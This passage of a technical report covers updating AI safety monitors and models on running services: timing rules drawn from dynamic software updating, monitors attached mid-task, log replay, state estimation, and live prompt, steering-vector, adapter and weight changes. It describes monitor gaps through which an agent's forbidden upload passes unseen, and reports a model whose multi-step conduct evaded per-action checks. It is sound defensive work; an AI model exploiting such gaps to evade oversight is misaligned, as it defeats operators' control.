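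The rule can also postpone an update forever. A server's main function usually contains a loop that never ends, so the function is always running. In the three programs that Hayden, Smith and colleagues tested, the rule blocked every update until they moved code out of such functions. Under any of these rules, a running function finishes in its old version, so a change to an endless loop takes effect only if the loop's body is a separate function that the program calls on each pass.

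A looser rule, *con-freeness*, lets programmers change a running function if the remaining old code won't use any function or data whose type has changed. Alternatively, programmers can choose the update points themselves, usually at the top of the request-handling loop, when the program is between requests.

The team compared these rules on real releases of OpenSSH, vsftpd and the chat server ngIRCd. They tried each update at every distinct moment in a set of test runs, for a total of 14.2 million trials.

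| Timing rule | Trials that failed | Share of harmless moments the rule allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.87 million (13%) | All |
| Con-freeness | About 49,000 (0.34%) | 68% |
| Never replace a running function | About 495 (0.003%) | 59% |
| Update points chosen by the programmer | None | 0.14% |

The chosen points were a small share of all possible moments, but the programs reached them so often that the wait was usually under a millisecond. The wait was longer for some requests, such as large file downloads.

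The zero failures at the programmer's points are weak evidence for using them, because those points covered only about 17,700 moments. The running-function rule allowed roughly 7.3 million harmless moments and 495 failures, or about one failure per 15,000 moments. That rate would produce only about one failure in 17,700 moments. The better argument for the programmer's points is that no request is half processed when the program reaches one.

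### Requests that pass through several components

When several programs share the work, checking one program's functions isn't enough to find a safe moment to switch. *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2015) describes a client that gets a token from an authentication service and sends it to a server, which then asks the service to verify it. A new version of the service uses different encryption and can't verify old tokens, so the request gets stuck if engineers replace the service between issuing a token and verifying it. At that moment the service isn't executing anything and has no internal state to convert, so engineers can't see the problem by inspecting the service alone.

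In 1990, Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee proposed a strict solution called *quiescence*. They treat related exchanges between components, such as issuing a token and later verifying it, as one transaction. A component is quiescent when it isn't taking part in any transaction and won't start one, and no other component has started or will start one that needs it. To reach this condition, the system stops new transactions that could involve the component and waits for the open ones to finish. This always works if every transaction finishes in a limited time. But replacing the authentication service also means holding up the client and the server, even though neither is changing.

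Yves Vandewoude and colleagues proposed a less disruptive rule, *tranquility*, in 2007. It allows a component to be replaced during an open transaction unless the component has already taken part and may have to take part again. Other components can keep working, but a busy component may never become tranquil because its transactions overlap. Tranquility also considers only the component's direct neighbours. In the token example, the client has finished with the authentication service, and the client's behaviour does not show that the server will call the service later, so the rule would permit the faulty switch.

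*Version consistency* requires a transaction, including all the work it causes in other components, to use only one version of a component. The system can switch the component before the transaction first uses it or after its last use, so it must track which transactions have used the component and may use it again.

A system can also keep both versions running and give each transaction a version number, which is an old technique. The patent *Method and apparatus for introducing program changes in program-controlled systems* describes a system number that changes with every program change. Each process records the number when it starts, and processes that began before a change continue to use the old function. Another patent, *Method of operating a data processing system having a dynamic software update*, describes two copies of a transaction system. The updated copy takes all new transactions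 while the other finishes its old ones. Both arrangements need room for two versions, and the old version has to remain until its last transaction finishes.

An and colleagues suggest watching the system to find a safe moment to switch. In their example, a small runtime monitor checks whether a token is waiting for verification and allows the switch only if no token is waiting. The monitor starts when someone requests an update, so it adds no overhead the rest of the time.

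### Linux, Erlang and Java

Ksplice, which patches a running Linux kernel, replaces a function only when it is on no call stack. To check this, Ksplice briefly stops all the processors and inspects every stack. If it finds none of the changed functions, it writes a jump at the start of each old function to its replacement. Otherwise it lets the machine continue and tries again later. This doesn't work for functions that are nearly always on some stack, such as the kernel's scheduler.

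Linux's built-in live patching switches one task (roughly, one thread of a program) at a time, so it doesn't need a moment that suits the whole machine. During the transition, the kernel sends each call to the old or new function depending on whether the calling task has switched. A sleeping task can switch once the kernel finds no changed function on its stack. Other tasks switch when they return from the kernel to ordinary program code, because they no longer have any kernel functions in progress. Marron's patent, which also describes the two-copy arrangement above, uses a similar idea. Its system marks each task as safe or unsafe for the new program, routes it accordingly, and completes the replacement when every task is safe.

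Some tasks don't switch for hours because they are asleep inside a changed function. The kernel periodically sends the remaining tasks a harmless signal, which causes many of them to wake and leave the kernel. Administrators can see which tasks are stuck and can force the transition to finish, but forcing it bypasses the safety check and prevents anyone from unloading the patch later. Only one patch can be in transition at a time, so a single stuck task can delay the next patch. Because tasks switch at different times, old and new code may use the same data during the transition.

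Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson designed for telephone switches, keeps two versions of each module in memory. A process keeps running its version until it makes a call that includes the module's name, which always runs the current version. Programmers usually put such a call in the loop that receives messages, so each process moves to the new code between messages. If engineers load a third version, Erlang removes the oldest and kills any process still running it. They can instead set Erlang to keep the oldest version while any process is using it, but then one slow process prevents the third version from loading.

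Killing a process is often acceptable in Erlang because a supervisor starts a replacement. The same rule would be much more disruptive on an agent platform that updated agents only between sessions. If two fixes were released during an agent's six-hour session, the first would leave the agent running the old version and the second would kill it.

Java programs run inside a virtual machine, which pauses their threads at *safe points* such as method calls and the ends of loops. The virtual machine uses these pauses to clear unused data from memory, and updating systems use them too. *Dynamic Software Updating in Java* notes that these systems delay or refuse changes to code that is running, and that a method with a long loop may never reach a suitable point. A safe point guarantees only that the virtual machine can account for the program's memory, so a customer's request may still be half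 finished.

### Pauses and overhead

The Java comparison measured how long four updating systems needed to change the body of one method. JooFlux took about 3 milliseconds, Jvolve 53, DCEVM 63 and Prose 686. JooFlux is fast because it only redirects calls, while Prose rewrites the program's code. However, JooFlux supports fewer kinds of change than Jvolve or DCEVM. The tests used a 2012 release of Ubuntu and similarly old versions of Java, so the differences between the systems are more informative than the exact times.

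Support for updates may also add overhead when no update is happening. Bazzi, Topp and Neamtiu argue in *How to Have Your Cake and Eat It Too* that an updatable program must generally have some overhead in normal operation, whatever mechanism it uses. But Pina (2016) claims to have a Java system with none, and Hayden (2012), in *Clear, Correct, and Efficient Dynamic Software Updates*, found essentially none in five C programs using the updating system Kitsune. Part of the disagreement may be about overhead that exists in principle but is too small to measure, such as checking one flag on each pass through a loop.

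An agent's harness could check for a new monitor before every tool call with similarly trivial overhead, since the model usually takes seconds to produce the call. The main overhead of a timing rule on an AI service is therefore likely to be the wait for a permitted moment, and the length of that wait depends on the work in progress.

### One request, two versions

None of these studies tested an AI service, so the rest of this section applies their rules by analogy. Suppose a gateway has an input classifier and an output classifier that work independently in version 1. In version 2, the input classifier labels each request "secrets" or "no secrets", and the output classifier runs a strict test for leaked credentials only when the label is "secrets".

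A request containing a database password arrives at noon. Version 1 of the input classifier approves it and writes no label. Five seconds later, while the model is still writing its answer, the engineers switch both classifiers to version 2. At 20 seconds past noon, the answer reaches version 2 of the output classifier, which looks for a label and finds none.

The result depends on how the new code handles a missing label, which its developers may never have considered:

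- If it treats the missing label as "no secrets", it skips the strict test and may let the password out.
- If it blocks unlabelled answers, it rejects harmless ones too. At 100 requests a second and 20 seconds per answer, about 2,000 requests are in progress when the engineers switch.
- If it waits for the label, the request hangs, much like the one in An and colleagues' token example.

Skipping the test is the most dangerous outcome because it looks normal in the log. The entry shows that version 2 of the output classifier allowed the answer, so an investigator could easily assume that the strict test ran. Recording each classifier's version would reveal the mismatch.

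The rule against replacing running functions doesn't help, because neither classifier is working on this request when the switch happens. Tranquility doesn't help either if the engineers apply it to each classifier separately, because the input classifier has finished its part and the output classifier hasn't begun. If they treat the pair as one component, tranquility prevents the switch, since the pair has already taken part and will be needed again. Quiescence also works, but the gateway has to hold new requests until the old ones finish.

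Version consistency is a better fit. The gateway gives each request a version number on arrival and sends it to the matching pair of classifiers, so this request gets version 1 of both. The engineers keep the old pair running until its last request finishes, which takes seconds or minutes for ordinary answers. The drawback is that four classifiers briefly run instead of two.

The engineers could instead make version 2 of the output classifier accept requests without a label and run the strict test on them. *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* proposes as a general condition that a new version should accept every input the old one accepted. If the old output classifier ignores labels, the engineers could also deploy the new input classifier first and replace the output classifier once all unlabelled requests have finished. But if the input classifier labels only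 the first message of a session, a six-hour agent that started before the deployment will never get a label.

### Token, tool call, turn or session

An AI service has four natural boundaries at which to switch versions. The smallest is the gap between two tokens. Inference servers usually process many requests together, and these start and finish at different times, so a busy server may never be between answers for all of them. After each step of the calculation, however, every request in the group is between tokens, which makes this a convenient time to replace an activation probe's weights. The old and new probes may then each score part of the same answer, and a running average would mix scores that aren't comparable. Changing the language model's weights at this boundary raises separate problems with the KV cache.

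The next boundary is after the model proposes a tool call and before the harness carries it out. This is the last chance for a hook to block the action. The harness repeats the same cycle for every call, so this point closely resembles the top of a server's request loop, where Hayden, Smith and colleagues had no failures. However, their three servers were single-threaded, while a harness may run several tools at once or start scripts that continue in the background. In that case, engineers have to wait for all the calls to finish or record which version approved each one.

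A *turn* runs from a user's message to the model's final reply. In a chat, a turn takes seconds, so switching between turns causes little delay and keeps each turn on one version. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a turn that lasts hours, so waiting for the turn to end can delay the switch for hours. OpenAI's end-of-turn reviews have the same weakness.

A *session* is the whole conversation or task. Waiting for it to end gives the strongest consistency, because no task ever sees two versions.

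| Boundary | Likely wait | Good use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Milliseconds | New weights for an activation probe | Two versions may score one answer |
| Tool call | Seconds, or as long as the slowest command | Hooks and other monitors that block actions | Background scripts continue across the boundary |
| Turn | Seconds in a chat, possibly hours for an agent | Classifiers that work together in a chat service | A long turn delays the monitor |
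| Session | Minutes to days | Harness changes that can't read the old session's records | Agents already at work stay unprotected |

An agent normally sends each model call to the gateway as a separate request, so paired classifiers can switch versions between calls without waiting for the turn to end.

### The agent at hour six

Suppose the task in the hypothetical case takes ten hours and the engineers switch versions only between sessions. The agent then works for another four hours without the credential monitor, while the release dashboard correctly shows that every new session is protected.

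Long sessions also make up a larger share of the sessions running at the moment of the switch than of all tasks started. Suppose 90% of tasks take six minutes and 10% take ten hours, and that tasks start at a steady rate. For every 100 tasks started, the short ones add up to 9 hours of running time and the long ones to 100 hours. At a random moment, about 92% of running sessions are therefore long, with five hours left on average. Waiting for each session to end before switching would leave most of the running agents unprotected for hours.

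Islam, Prokhorenko and Babar (2022) point out in *Runtime Software Patching* that delaying a patch gives attackers more time to exploit the fault. They describe temporary patches that disable the vulnerable code while developers prepare and test a proper repair. The engineers could similarly block all connections from the sandbox except those to the two databases the task needs. This rule is cruder than the credential monitor and may interrupt legitimate work, but it doesn't depend on knowing which passwords the agent has read.

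Switching at the next tool call is usually the best choice for the credential monitor. The agent keeps its transcript and sandbox, and the wait is only seconds unless a command is running. The monitor is new, so no older version has left data in a format it can't read. The agent's actions will differ from those in the first six hours, but that is the purpose of installing the monitor. The engineers still have to deal with the monitor's empty list of credentials.

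If a command is already running, the operators have to decide how long to wait. A 40-minute test suite in a closed sandbox may be safe to let finish. A script with open network access may not be, and they can freeze the sandbox or cut off its connections while they inspect the script. Killing the command is riskier in this case because the agent is moving a payment database, and a half-finished transfer could leave records missing or duplicated.

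Linux's handling of stuck tasks suggests a procedure for the whole service. Each harness reports which monitor version it is using, and the engineers keep a list of agents that haven't switched. An agent waiting for a person's approval can switch immediately, since no tool is running. After a deadline, perhaps ten minutes, the service pauses the remaining agents at their next tool call and gives the list to a person. Forcing the switch in the middle of a command should be a separate decision, made for each agent.

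## Carrying state over and starting a monitor mid-task

The credential monitor can start safely at the agent's next tool call, but its list of credentials will be empty. If the engineers are replacing an older monitor, they can convert the data it collected. If there was no older monitor, they have to reconstruct the data from other records or do without it.

### Converting old data

*Kitsune* (Hayden, Saur and colleagues, 2014) illustrates state transformers with a small server that stores numbers and looks them up on request. The old version keeps one count of all requests, and the new version keeps separate counts of reads and writes. If the old count is 1,000 at the switch, the transformer has to fill in both new counts, but the old program never recorded how many of those requests were writes.

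The programmer could set both counts to 1,000, which is too high for at least one of them, or guess that nine in ten requests were reads and set the counts to 900 reads and 100 writes, which keeps the total right. The better choice depends on what the program does with the counts. If a monitor stops an agent after 500 writes, starting the write count at 1,000 may stop the agent too early, and starting it at 100 may let the agent exceed the limit.

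In another of the team's examples, the new version also stores which client set each number. The transformer gives existing entries the client number −1, presumably to mark the client as unknown. This avoids guessing which client set them, but the new code has to handle −1 correctly.

### Converting at once or on first use

*Eager* conversion transforms all the old data during the switch. *Lazy* conversion leaves each item in its old format until the new code first uses it. Kitsune is eager, while Ginseng, an earlier updating system for C programs, is lazy.

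*Practical Dynamic Software Updating for C* (Neamtiu, Hicks and colleagues, 2006) explains how Ginseng converts a running program's data to a new format. Its compiler adds a version number and spare space for growth to each piece of data whose format might change. It also inserts a check wherever the program uses that data. If the version number is out of date, the check runs the transformers needed to convert the data to the current format and overwrites the old data. Data last used in version 1 may have to go through two transformers to reach version 3.

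Ginseng avoids a long pause, but the program has to keep running the checks. In the team's tests, file transfers ran at about normal speed. A mathematical library that constantly used data that needed these checks took 129% longer, and hand-tuning reduced the slowdown to 42%. Programmers also can't control when a transformer runs, so it has to give the right result whenever it does.

Kitsune needs no such checks. During the switch, it follows the program's pointers from one item to the next and converts what it finds. In a test on the data store Redis with 4 million entries, converting every entry took 15.3 seconds, compared with 22 seconds to load the data from disk after a restart. When the entries' format stayed the same, the pause was about 20 milliseconds, because the team had changed 42 lines of Redis so that an update no longer had to visit every entry.

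A monitor's list of credentials is normally tiny by comparison, so eager conversion is usually better. With lazy conversion, the transformer might first run when the agent tries to misuse a credential, which is a bad time to discover a mistake in the transformer. Memory would also contain a mixture of old and new formats, so a copy of it would be harder to interpret after an incident.

### Effort and errors

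Neither system required much handwritten code. Neamtiu and colleagues updated three servers through at least three years of releases. They changed 40 to 50 lines of each program to prepare it and wrote 49 to 162 lines of transformers. They also needed 244 to 930 lines for changed global variables, but much of this was copying. Ginseng generated the rest of each update by comparing the old and new versions.

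For Kitsune, Hayden and colleagues changed 99 to 529 lines in each of six programs and wrote 27 to 297 lines of transformers. Both teams updated the file server vsftpd over similar periods, and each system required a little over 210 lines in total. Kitsune required more changes to the program but fewer lines of transformers.

Snort, one of the six Kitsune programs, is a runtime monitor that inspects network traffic for attacks and can block suspicious packets. Restarting it interrupts this protection and discards what it has stored about connections in progress. Snort can reload some of its rules while it runs, but not its own code. Kitsune replaced the code in about 0.4 seconds. The team replayed recorded traffic with and without an update and got the same packet counts and attack logs.

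This is good evidence that a monitor can keep its state through an update, although Snort monitors network packets, not AI agents. Snort was also the hardest of the six programs to update. The team hadn't written it and had to work out what its many nested data structures meant. Developers updating their own monitor should find this easier.

The errors that Hayden and colleagues describe are more worrying than the effort. Programmers using Kitsune have to mark which pointers lead to a whole array, because C doesn't record this. If they forget, Kitsune treats the pointer as leading to a single item and carries over only that one. In the team's tests, such mistakes eventually caused a crash, which revealed them. But a monitor that carried over only one of 30 credentials might keep running with no visible fault and allow the agent to misuse the other 29.

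The team recommends testing an update to the same version, since the data should then be the same before and after. For a monitor, engineers could also compare its verdicts on recorded events, as the team did with Snort.

### When the old data isn't enough

Sometimes no transformer can produce the state that the new version needs. Neamtiu and colleagues found this when they updated the login server sshd. The new release checked during login whether a user's password had expired and, if it had, disabled network connection forwarding for that user. Users who were already logged in had passed the login stage, so the new rule never applied to them. The operators could disconnect them, but that would defeat the purpose of updating without a restart.

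The vsftpd update discussed earlier, which limited connections from a single host, had a similar problem. The new version's table didn't include connections that were already open, so when one of them closed, the server would have tried to reduce a count that didn't exist. The team changed the new version to ignore unknown connections. That prevented the error but left the older connections out of the count.

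The general condition is simple. Let *s*(*h*) be the old program's state after a history *h*, and let *m*(*h*) be the state the new version needs. A transformer can calculate *m* from *s* only if

*s*(*h*₁) = *s*(*h*₂) implies *m*(*h*₁) = *m*(*h*₂)

for any two possible histories. If two histories leave the same old state but need different new ones, the transformer will be wrong for at least one of them. The missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as a log.

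### A monitor that starts at event 500

A new monitor has this problem with every agent already working on a task. The credential monitor in the hypothetical case needs a list of passwords, but a simpler rule shows the difficulty. Under this rule, an agent that has read a credential file must not upload to an outside host. A monitor can enforce the rule with two states, *clean* and *exposed*.

| Current state | Event | Next state | Verdict |
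|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Agent reads a credential file | Exposed | Allow |
| Clean | Agent uploads to an outside host | Clean | Allow |
| Exposed | Agent uploads to an outside host | Exposed | Block |
| Either | Anything else | Unchanged | Allow |

Suppose the agent reads a credential file at event 120, engineers attach the monitor at event 500, and the agent tries to upload a file to an outside host at event 620. A monitor that had run from the beginning would have entered the exposed state at event 120 and would block the upload. The late monitor starts in the clean state and receives no credential read after event 500, so it allows the upload, and the log shows an ordinary approval.

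With other rules, a monitor that starts late blocks actions it should allow. Suppose an agent needs a person's approval before deleting a table, and the person gave it at event 120. A monitor that starts at event 500 in a "not approved" state will block the approved deletion. Users will probably complain about this, but the wrongly allowed upload may go unnoticed.

### Recovering the missing history

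Replaying the log is the best remedy when the log is complete. The engineers feed events 1 to 499 to the monitor in order, with blocking turned off, and it enters the exposed state at event 120. It then blocks the upload at event 620.

A monitor can start mid-task if something has recorded the relevant events since the task began. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues distinguish the monitor, which compares observations with a rule, from the instrumentation that supplies the observations. They advise developers to keep collecting logs after deployment to study failures the monitors missed. A monitor added later can use the same logs to catch up on earlier events.

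Replaying an incomplete log can leave the monitor in the wrong state. If a script read the credential file but the log records only that the agent started the script, the replay will end in the clean state. The engineers may then trust the monitor more than they would have without a replay, even though its state is just as wrong.

A replay may also reveal an upload at event 300, before the monitor was attached. The monitor should report it, but no choice of starting state can undo the upload. *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* similarly notes that a run as a whole can't be correct if the program's output before a bug fix already violates that fix.

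Without a usable log, the monitor can track every state it might be in and return "unknown" when those states lead to different verdicts. At event 500 it could be either clean or exposed, so it applies each later event to both states. When the agent tries to upload at event 620, one state leads to "allow" and the other to "block", so the monitor returns "unknown". The engineers still have to decide whether an upload with that verdict goes ahead, stops or waits for a person.

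If the agent reads another credential file after event 500, both possible states become "exposed" and the monitor's state is known again. Otherwise the uncertainty lasts until the task ends, because no event in this rule leads back to the clean state. An "unknown" verdict works better for rules with frequent resets, such as one that applies only while a particular file is open.

A monitor could also estimate which state is more likely. Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues developed such a method in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (2011) for monitors that skip some events to reduce overhead. The method uses a *hidden Markov model* to fill gaps in the record and estimate the probability that the program has obeyed a rule. This kind of model represents a system as moving between states that an observer can't see directly, and assigns a probability to each move and to each observation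 in a given state.

In the example, suppose earlier tasks suggest that a clean agent has a 0.2% chance of reading a credential file at each event. The chance that it has read one during 499 unobserved events is

1 − 0.998⁴⁹⁹ ≈ 63%

Now suppose the monitor observes a database login at event 510, and such logins are ten times as common among exposed agents as among clean ones. The odds that the agent is exposed rise from about 1.7:1 to about 17:1, a probability of 94%. If the engineers had set the monitor to block uploads at 90%, it would have allowed an upload at event 505 and blocked the same upload at event 620, although the agent was exposed the whole time.

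The probabilities also come from earlier tasks, which may not resemble what an agent does once it has started to misbehave. Estimation therefore seems more useful for deciding which agents to examine first than for blocking. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues used estimates to set priorities in *Adaptive Runtime Verification*. Their method switches monitoring on and off for each monitor instance, partly according to how likely a violation is in the near future.

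*Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering*, by Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues, describes a method that lets engineers trade accuracy against overhead and adds "peek events", which are low-overhead partial observations. Searching an agent's current prompt for anything that looks like a password would be a comparable check. But all three methods were designed for ordinary programs, so their accuracy on AI agents is uncertain.

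The most cautious remedy is to start the monitor in the exposed state, as if the agent had already read a credential file. This gives the right verdict at event 620, but it also blocks outside uploads by agents that have never read one. If 100 of 1,000 running agents have read a credential file, the monitor restricts the other 900 unnecessarily.

In the hypothetical case, assuming the worst means filling the credential monitor's list with every credential the agent could have reached. The engineers can find many of these by searching the sandbox and checking the agent's permissions. The resulting restrictions might be unacceptable for a whole task but tolerable for the short time a replay takes, so the engineers can start with the worst case and relax the restrictions once the replay has finished.

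### Handing over without a gap

The agent may keep producing events during a replay. If the engineers replay the log first and connect the monitor to live events afterwards, the monitor never receives what happened in between. They can prevent this by connecting it first:

1. Give every event a sequence number, connect the monitor to the live events, and store them in a buffer without judging them.
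2. Replay the log from the first event up to the one just before the first buffered event.
3. Process the buffered events in order while new ones join the end of the queue.
4. When the buffer is empty, briefly hold the agent's next action, process any event that has just arrived, and turn on blocking.

The monitor takes every event before the first buffered one from the log and the rest from the buffer, so it processes each event once. If the log is a few entries behind, the replay has to wait for them. If an event number is missing, the monitor should go back to assuming the worst case until someone finds the event.

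Suppose the log contains 40,000 events, the monitor processes 2,000 a second, and 50 new ones arrive each second. The replay takes 20 seconds, during which 1,000 events collect in the buffer. The monitor then clears the buffer at a net rate of 1,950 events a second, which takes another 0.5 seconds. The whole handover therefore takes about 20.5 seconds. In general, with *L* logged events, *r* events processed per second and *a* arriving per second, the time is

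*t* = *L* / (*r* − *a*)

This gives 40,000 / 1,950 ≈ 20.5 seconds. If *a* is at least as large as *r*, the monitor never catches up.

About 1,000 events pass without an accurate verdict during the handover, and one of them could be the forbidden upload. During those 20 seconds, the engineers can either pause the agent or block all its outside uploads. For an agent that is moving a payment database, blocking uploads is probably less disruptive.

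Starting from an earlier monitor's saved state can shorten the wait. If that state was saved at event 39,000, the new monitor has to replay only 1,000 events, which takes about half a second. But this works only if a transformer can convert the saved state. If the old monitor stored only the word "exposed" and the new one needs a record of which credential the agent read, the engineers have to replay the whole log.

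### Monitors that read the whole transcript

The two-state rule depends on one earlier event, but some misconduct is visible only across a long sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Individual steps could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome OpenAI wouldn't have approved. Checks on single actions missed this, as did OpenAI's pre-deployment tests. OpenAI found the problem during limited internal use and paused access to the model.

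The company then built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

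This supports monitoring whole tasks, but the account doesn't give a detection rate. The model may not have repeated its earlier misconduct in the test, because of chance and imperfect copies of the original environments. Replaying a fixed log through a monitor avoids that problem. OpenAI also changed the model and the monitoring together, so the quiet weeks can't be credited to the monitor alone. The company doesn't describe attaching the monitor to tasks already in progress, and it may have avoided starting mid-task by pausing access first.

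A monitor of this kind is usually a language model, which can take much longer to catch up than a fixed rule. If each event adds 200 tokens to the transcript and the reviewer model processes 10,000 tokens a second, it can review 50 events a second. New events arrive at the same rate in the handover example, so the reviewer never catches up.

If the engineers pause the agent, the reviewer needs 800 seconds (over 13 minutes) to read the 40,000 logged events. The events amount to 8 million tokens, too many for a million-token context window, so the reviewer would have to read them in parts and carry notes from one part to the next. Several copies of the reviewer could read different parts at the same time, which works well for finding a single credential read but less well for finding a harmful sequence whose steps are spread over several parts.

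The cost rises further if the reviewer rereads the transcript after every event. Reading *n* events of *k* tokens once takes *kn* tokens, but rereading everything after each event takes

*k* · *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

If the reviewer rereads the whole history at each new event, 500 events of 200 tokens require it to read about 25 million tokens, compared with 100,000 if it reads each event once. A KV cache avoids most of the repeated work if the server keeps it and the earlier text stays the same. The reviewer can also rely on notes instead of rereading, but the notes may omit a detail that matters later.

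Catching up is even harder when the agent has condensed its context. Suppose the harness replaced events 1 to 400 with a summary that mentions a connection to the test database but not the credential file. A reviewer that starts at event 500 and reads only the agent's current prompt can't tell that the agent read the credential file at event 120. If a separate log holds the original transcript, the reviewer can read that. If nobody stored it, the engineers have to accept an "unknown" verdict, use an estimate or assume the worst case.

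The summary is worth keeping too, because it shows what the agent was working from after event 400. A reviewer with only the original transcript might conclude that the agent deliberately ignored an instruction, when the instruction had dropped out of its prompt. The agent may also forget an instruction that is still in its prompt. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long tasks. To investigate which happened, the reviewer needs the original text, the summary and the number of the event at which the summary replaced the text.

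## Changing the model itself while it serves users

Engineers can also leave the monitors as they are and change the model's behaviour. In the hypothetical case, they might make the coding agent less inclined to use a credential outside its task. The changes range from editing a sentence in the system prompt to replacing the model's weights. Larger changes can alter behaviour more thoroughly, but they need more preparation and have more side effects.

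### Prompts and decoding rules

The lightest change is a new sentence in the system prompt, such as "Use a credential only for the purpose you read it for." Adding or deleting it takes effect at the next model call. The model may not follow the sentence, particularly late in a long task. The sentence can also affect work it wasn't meant for. For example, an agent might refuse to open a configuration file that its task requires.

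A *decoding rule* changes how the server chooses the next token. The model gives each possible token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the server converts the scores into probabilities. A rule adds a number *b*ᵢ to some of them first:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)

With *b*ᵢ = −5, the odds of token *i* fall by a factor of about 148, and with *b*ᵢ = −∞ the server never chooses it. Engineers can turn the rule on or off between two tokens. It works well against fixed strings, such as a leaked access key, but badly against harmful actions, which rarely have fixed wording. If the engineers ban the usual command for uploading a file, the agent can write a short script to upload it instead. Banning a token may also disrupt harmless words that contain it.

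### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that the server adds to the model's activations at a chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Developers often find *v* by running the model on contrasting examples, such as answers that refuse and answers that comply, and subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. The number α sets the vector's strength. As with an activation probe, the server's code must already give access to the layer. If it does, engineers can turn the vector on between one token and the next, and turn it off by setting α to 0.

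The side effects can reach the model's existing safeguards. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that a vector made for another purpose can change how often jailbreaks succeed if it overlaps the direction in the activations that is linked to refusal. Developers can subtract the overlap. If *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *r*) *r*

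This consistently reduced the effect on jailbreaks in Qwen models of several sizes, but didn't eliminate it. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) instead builds the protection into the vector's training by penalising any drop in refusals of harmful requests and any rise in refusals of harmless ones.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested steering methods meant to stop models refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. Nearly all helped, with some loss of safety. But models steered with one method often gave correct answers in the wrong format. This is a nuisance in a chat, but an agent's harness can't carry out a tool call it can't parse.

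### Low-rank adapters

A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, is a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the model calculates with

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is small. Training changes only *A* and *B*. If *d* and *k* are both 8,192 and *r* is 16, the adapter has 262,144 numbers for a matrix of 67 million, or about 0.4%.

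vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains how to add one to a running server. The operator must have started the server with adapters enabled and with a setting that permits changes at run time. An engineer then sends the server the adapter's name and location, and the server loads it. A second command unloads it by name. The base model stays in memory throughout.

Loading an adapter doesn't patch any requests by itself, because each request has to specify the adapter in the field that normally names the model. The gateway therefore has to redirect traffic to the adapter's name. This is convenient for a gradual release, and engineers can undo the patch by redirecting traffic to the base model. However, vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, so engineers can't simply add the safety patch for customers who already use their own adapter.

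vLLM can also replace an adapter under its existing name. Requests then pick up the new version without any redirection, but the same name in the log now refers to two different sets of weights. A new name for every version avoids this.

SGLang, another open-source inference server, has similar commands. Its *LoRA Serving* recommends setting the largest permitted rank and the list of adaptable matrices at start-up. Otherwise, the server infers them from the first adapters it loads. If those adapters are small, a safety patch added during an incident might not fit, and the team would have to restart the server. The team should also *pin* the patch, which reserves a place for it in GPU memory so that other adapters can't push it out.

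Other details can catch engineers out:

- Some services process the prompt on one group of machines and generate the answer on another. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* tells operators of such a vLLM service to load the adapter on both.
- Modular's *LoRA adapters* requires operators to switch off prefix caching, which reuses stored work between requests with the same beginning. Being ready for a patch then slows the service even when there is no patch.
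- Adapters for models built from many specialised sub-networks come in two file layouts. On a server that accepts both, vLLM doesn't check which layout an adapter has, and a wrong declaration produces nonsense output without an error at loading.

The loading command is also a security risk, and vLLM warns against enabling it in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. An attacker with access to it might weaken the model's safeguards, and a careless developer can do so by accident. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes adapters trained on specialist material without safety examples. When these adapters are combined with the model, it stops refusing harmful requests.

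### Replacing all the weights

A company can replace all of a model's weights by starting new server copies with the new weights and moving traffic to them, or by overwriting the weights inside running servers. The commands for overwriting exist mainly for reinforcement learning, where some machines generate answers with the model while others train it and keep sending back new weights.

According to vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning*, the engineer pauses generation, transfers the weights, gives them a version label and resumes. Requests in progress at the pause can end immediately with partial answers, run to completion before the change, or freeze and continue afterwards. If an outside load balancer distributes traffic among independent servers, the engineer has to repeat the commands on each one. In the hypothetical case, that means pausing 200 servers, any of which could stay on the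 old version.

SGLang accepts new weights from disk, from memory shared with the training program, or over a network. The project recommends loading from disk for reliability, because the saved file remains the authoritative copy and new servers can load it too. The update commands require an administrator's key. In the worker server that SGLang's *RL Admin Control* describes, an update from disk fails while requests are active unless the engineer cancels them or has already moved them back to the queue.

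A weight transfer can fail halfway. SGLang's engine for diffusion models, which generate images and video, reloads the original weights if any part of the new set fails to load. If the reload also fails, the engine reports an error, since the model may now contain a mix of old and new weights.

Large models are slow to load from disk. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) measured about 495 seconds for a trillion-parameter model. When the inference server restarted, a separate process that had kept the weights in GPU memory cut the loading time to 0.63 seconds and total start-up from 8.8 minutes to about 32 seconds. This method would speed up switching back to old weights only if the GPUs had room for both versions.

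Full replacement can change anything the model does. Undoing it requires an exact copy of the old weights, which an investigator will want anyway.

### Old cache entries and new weights

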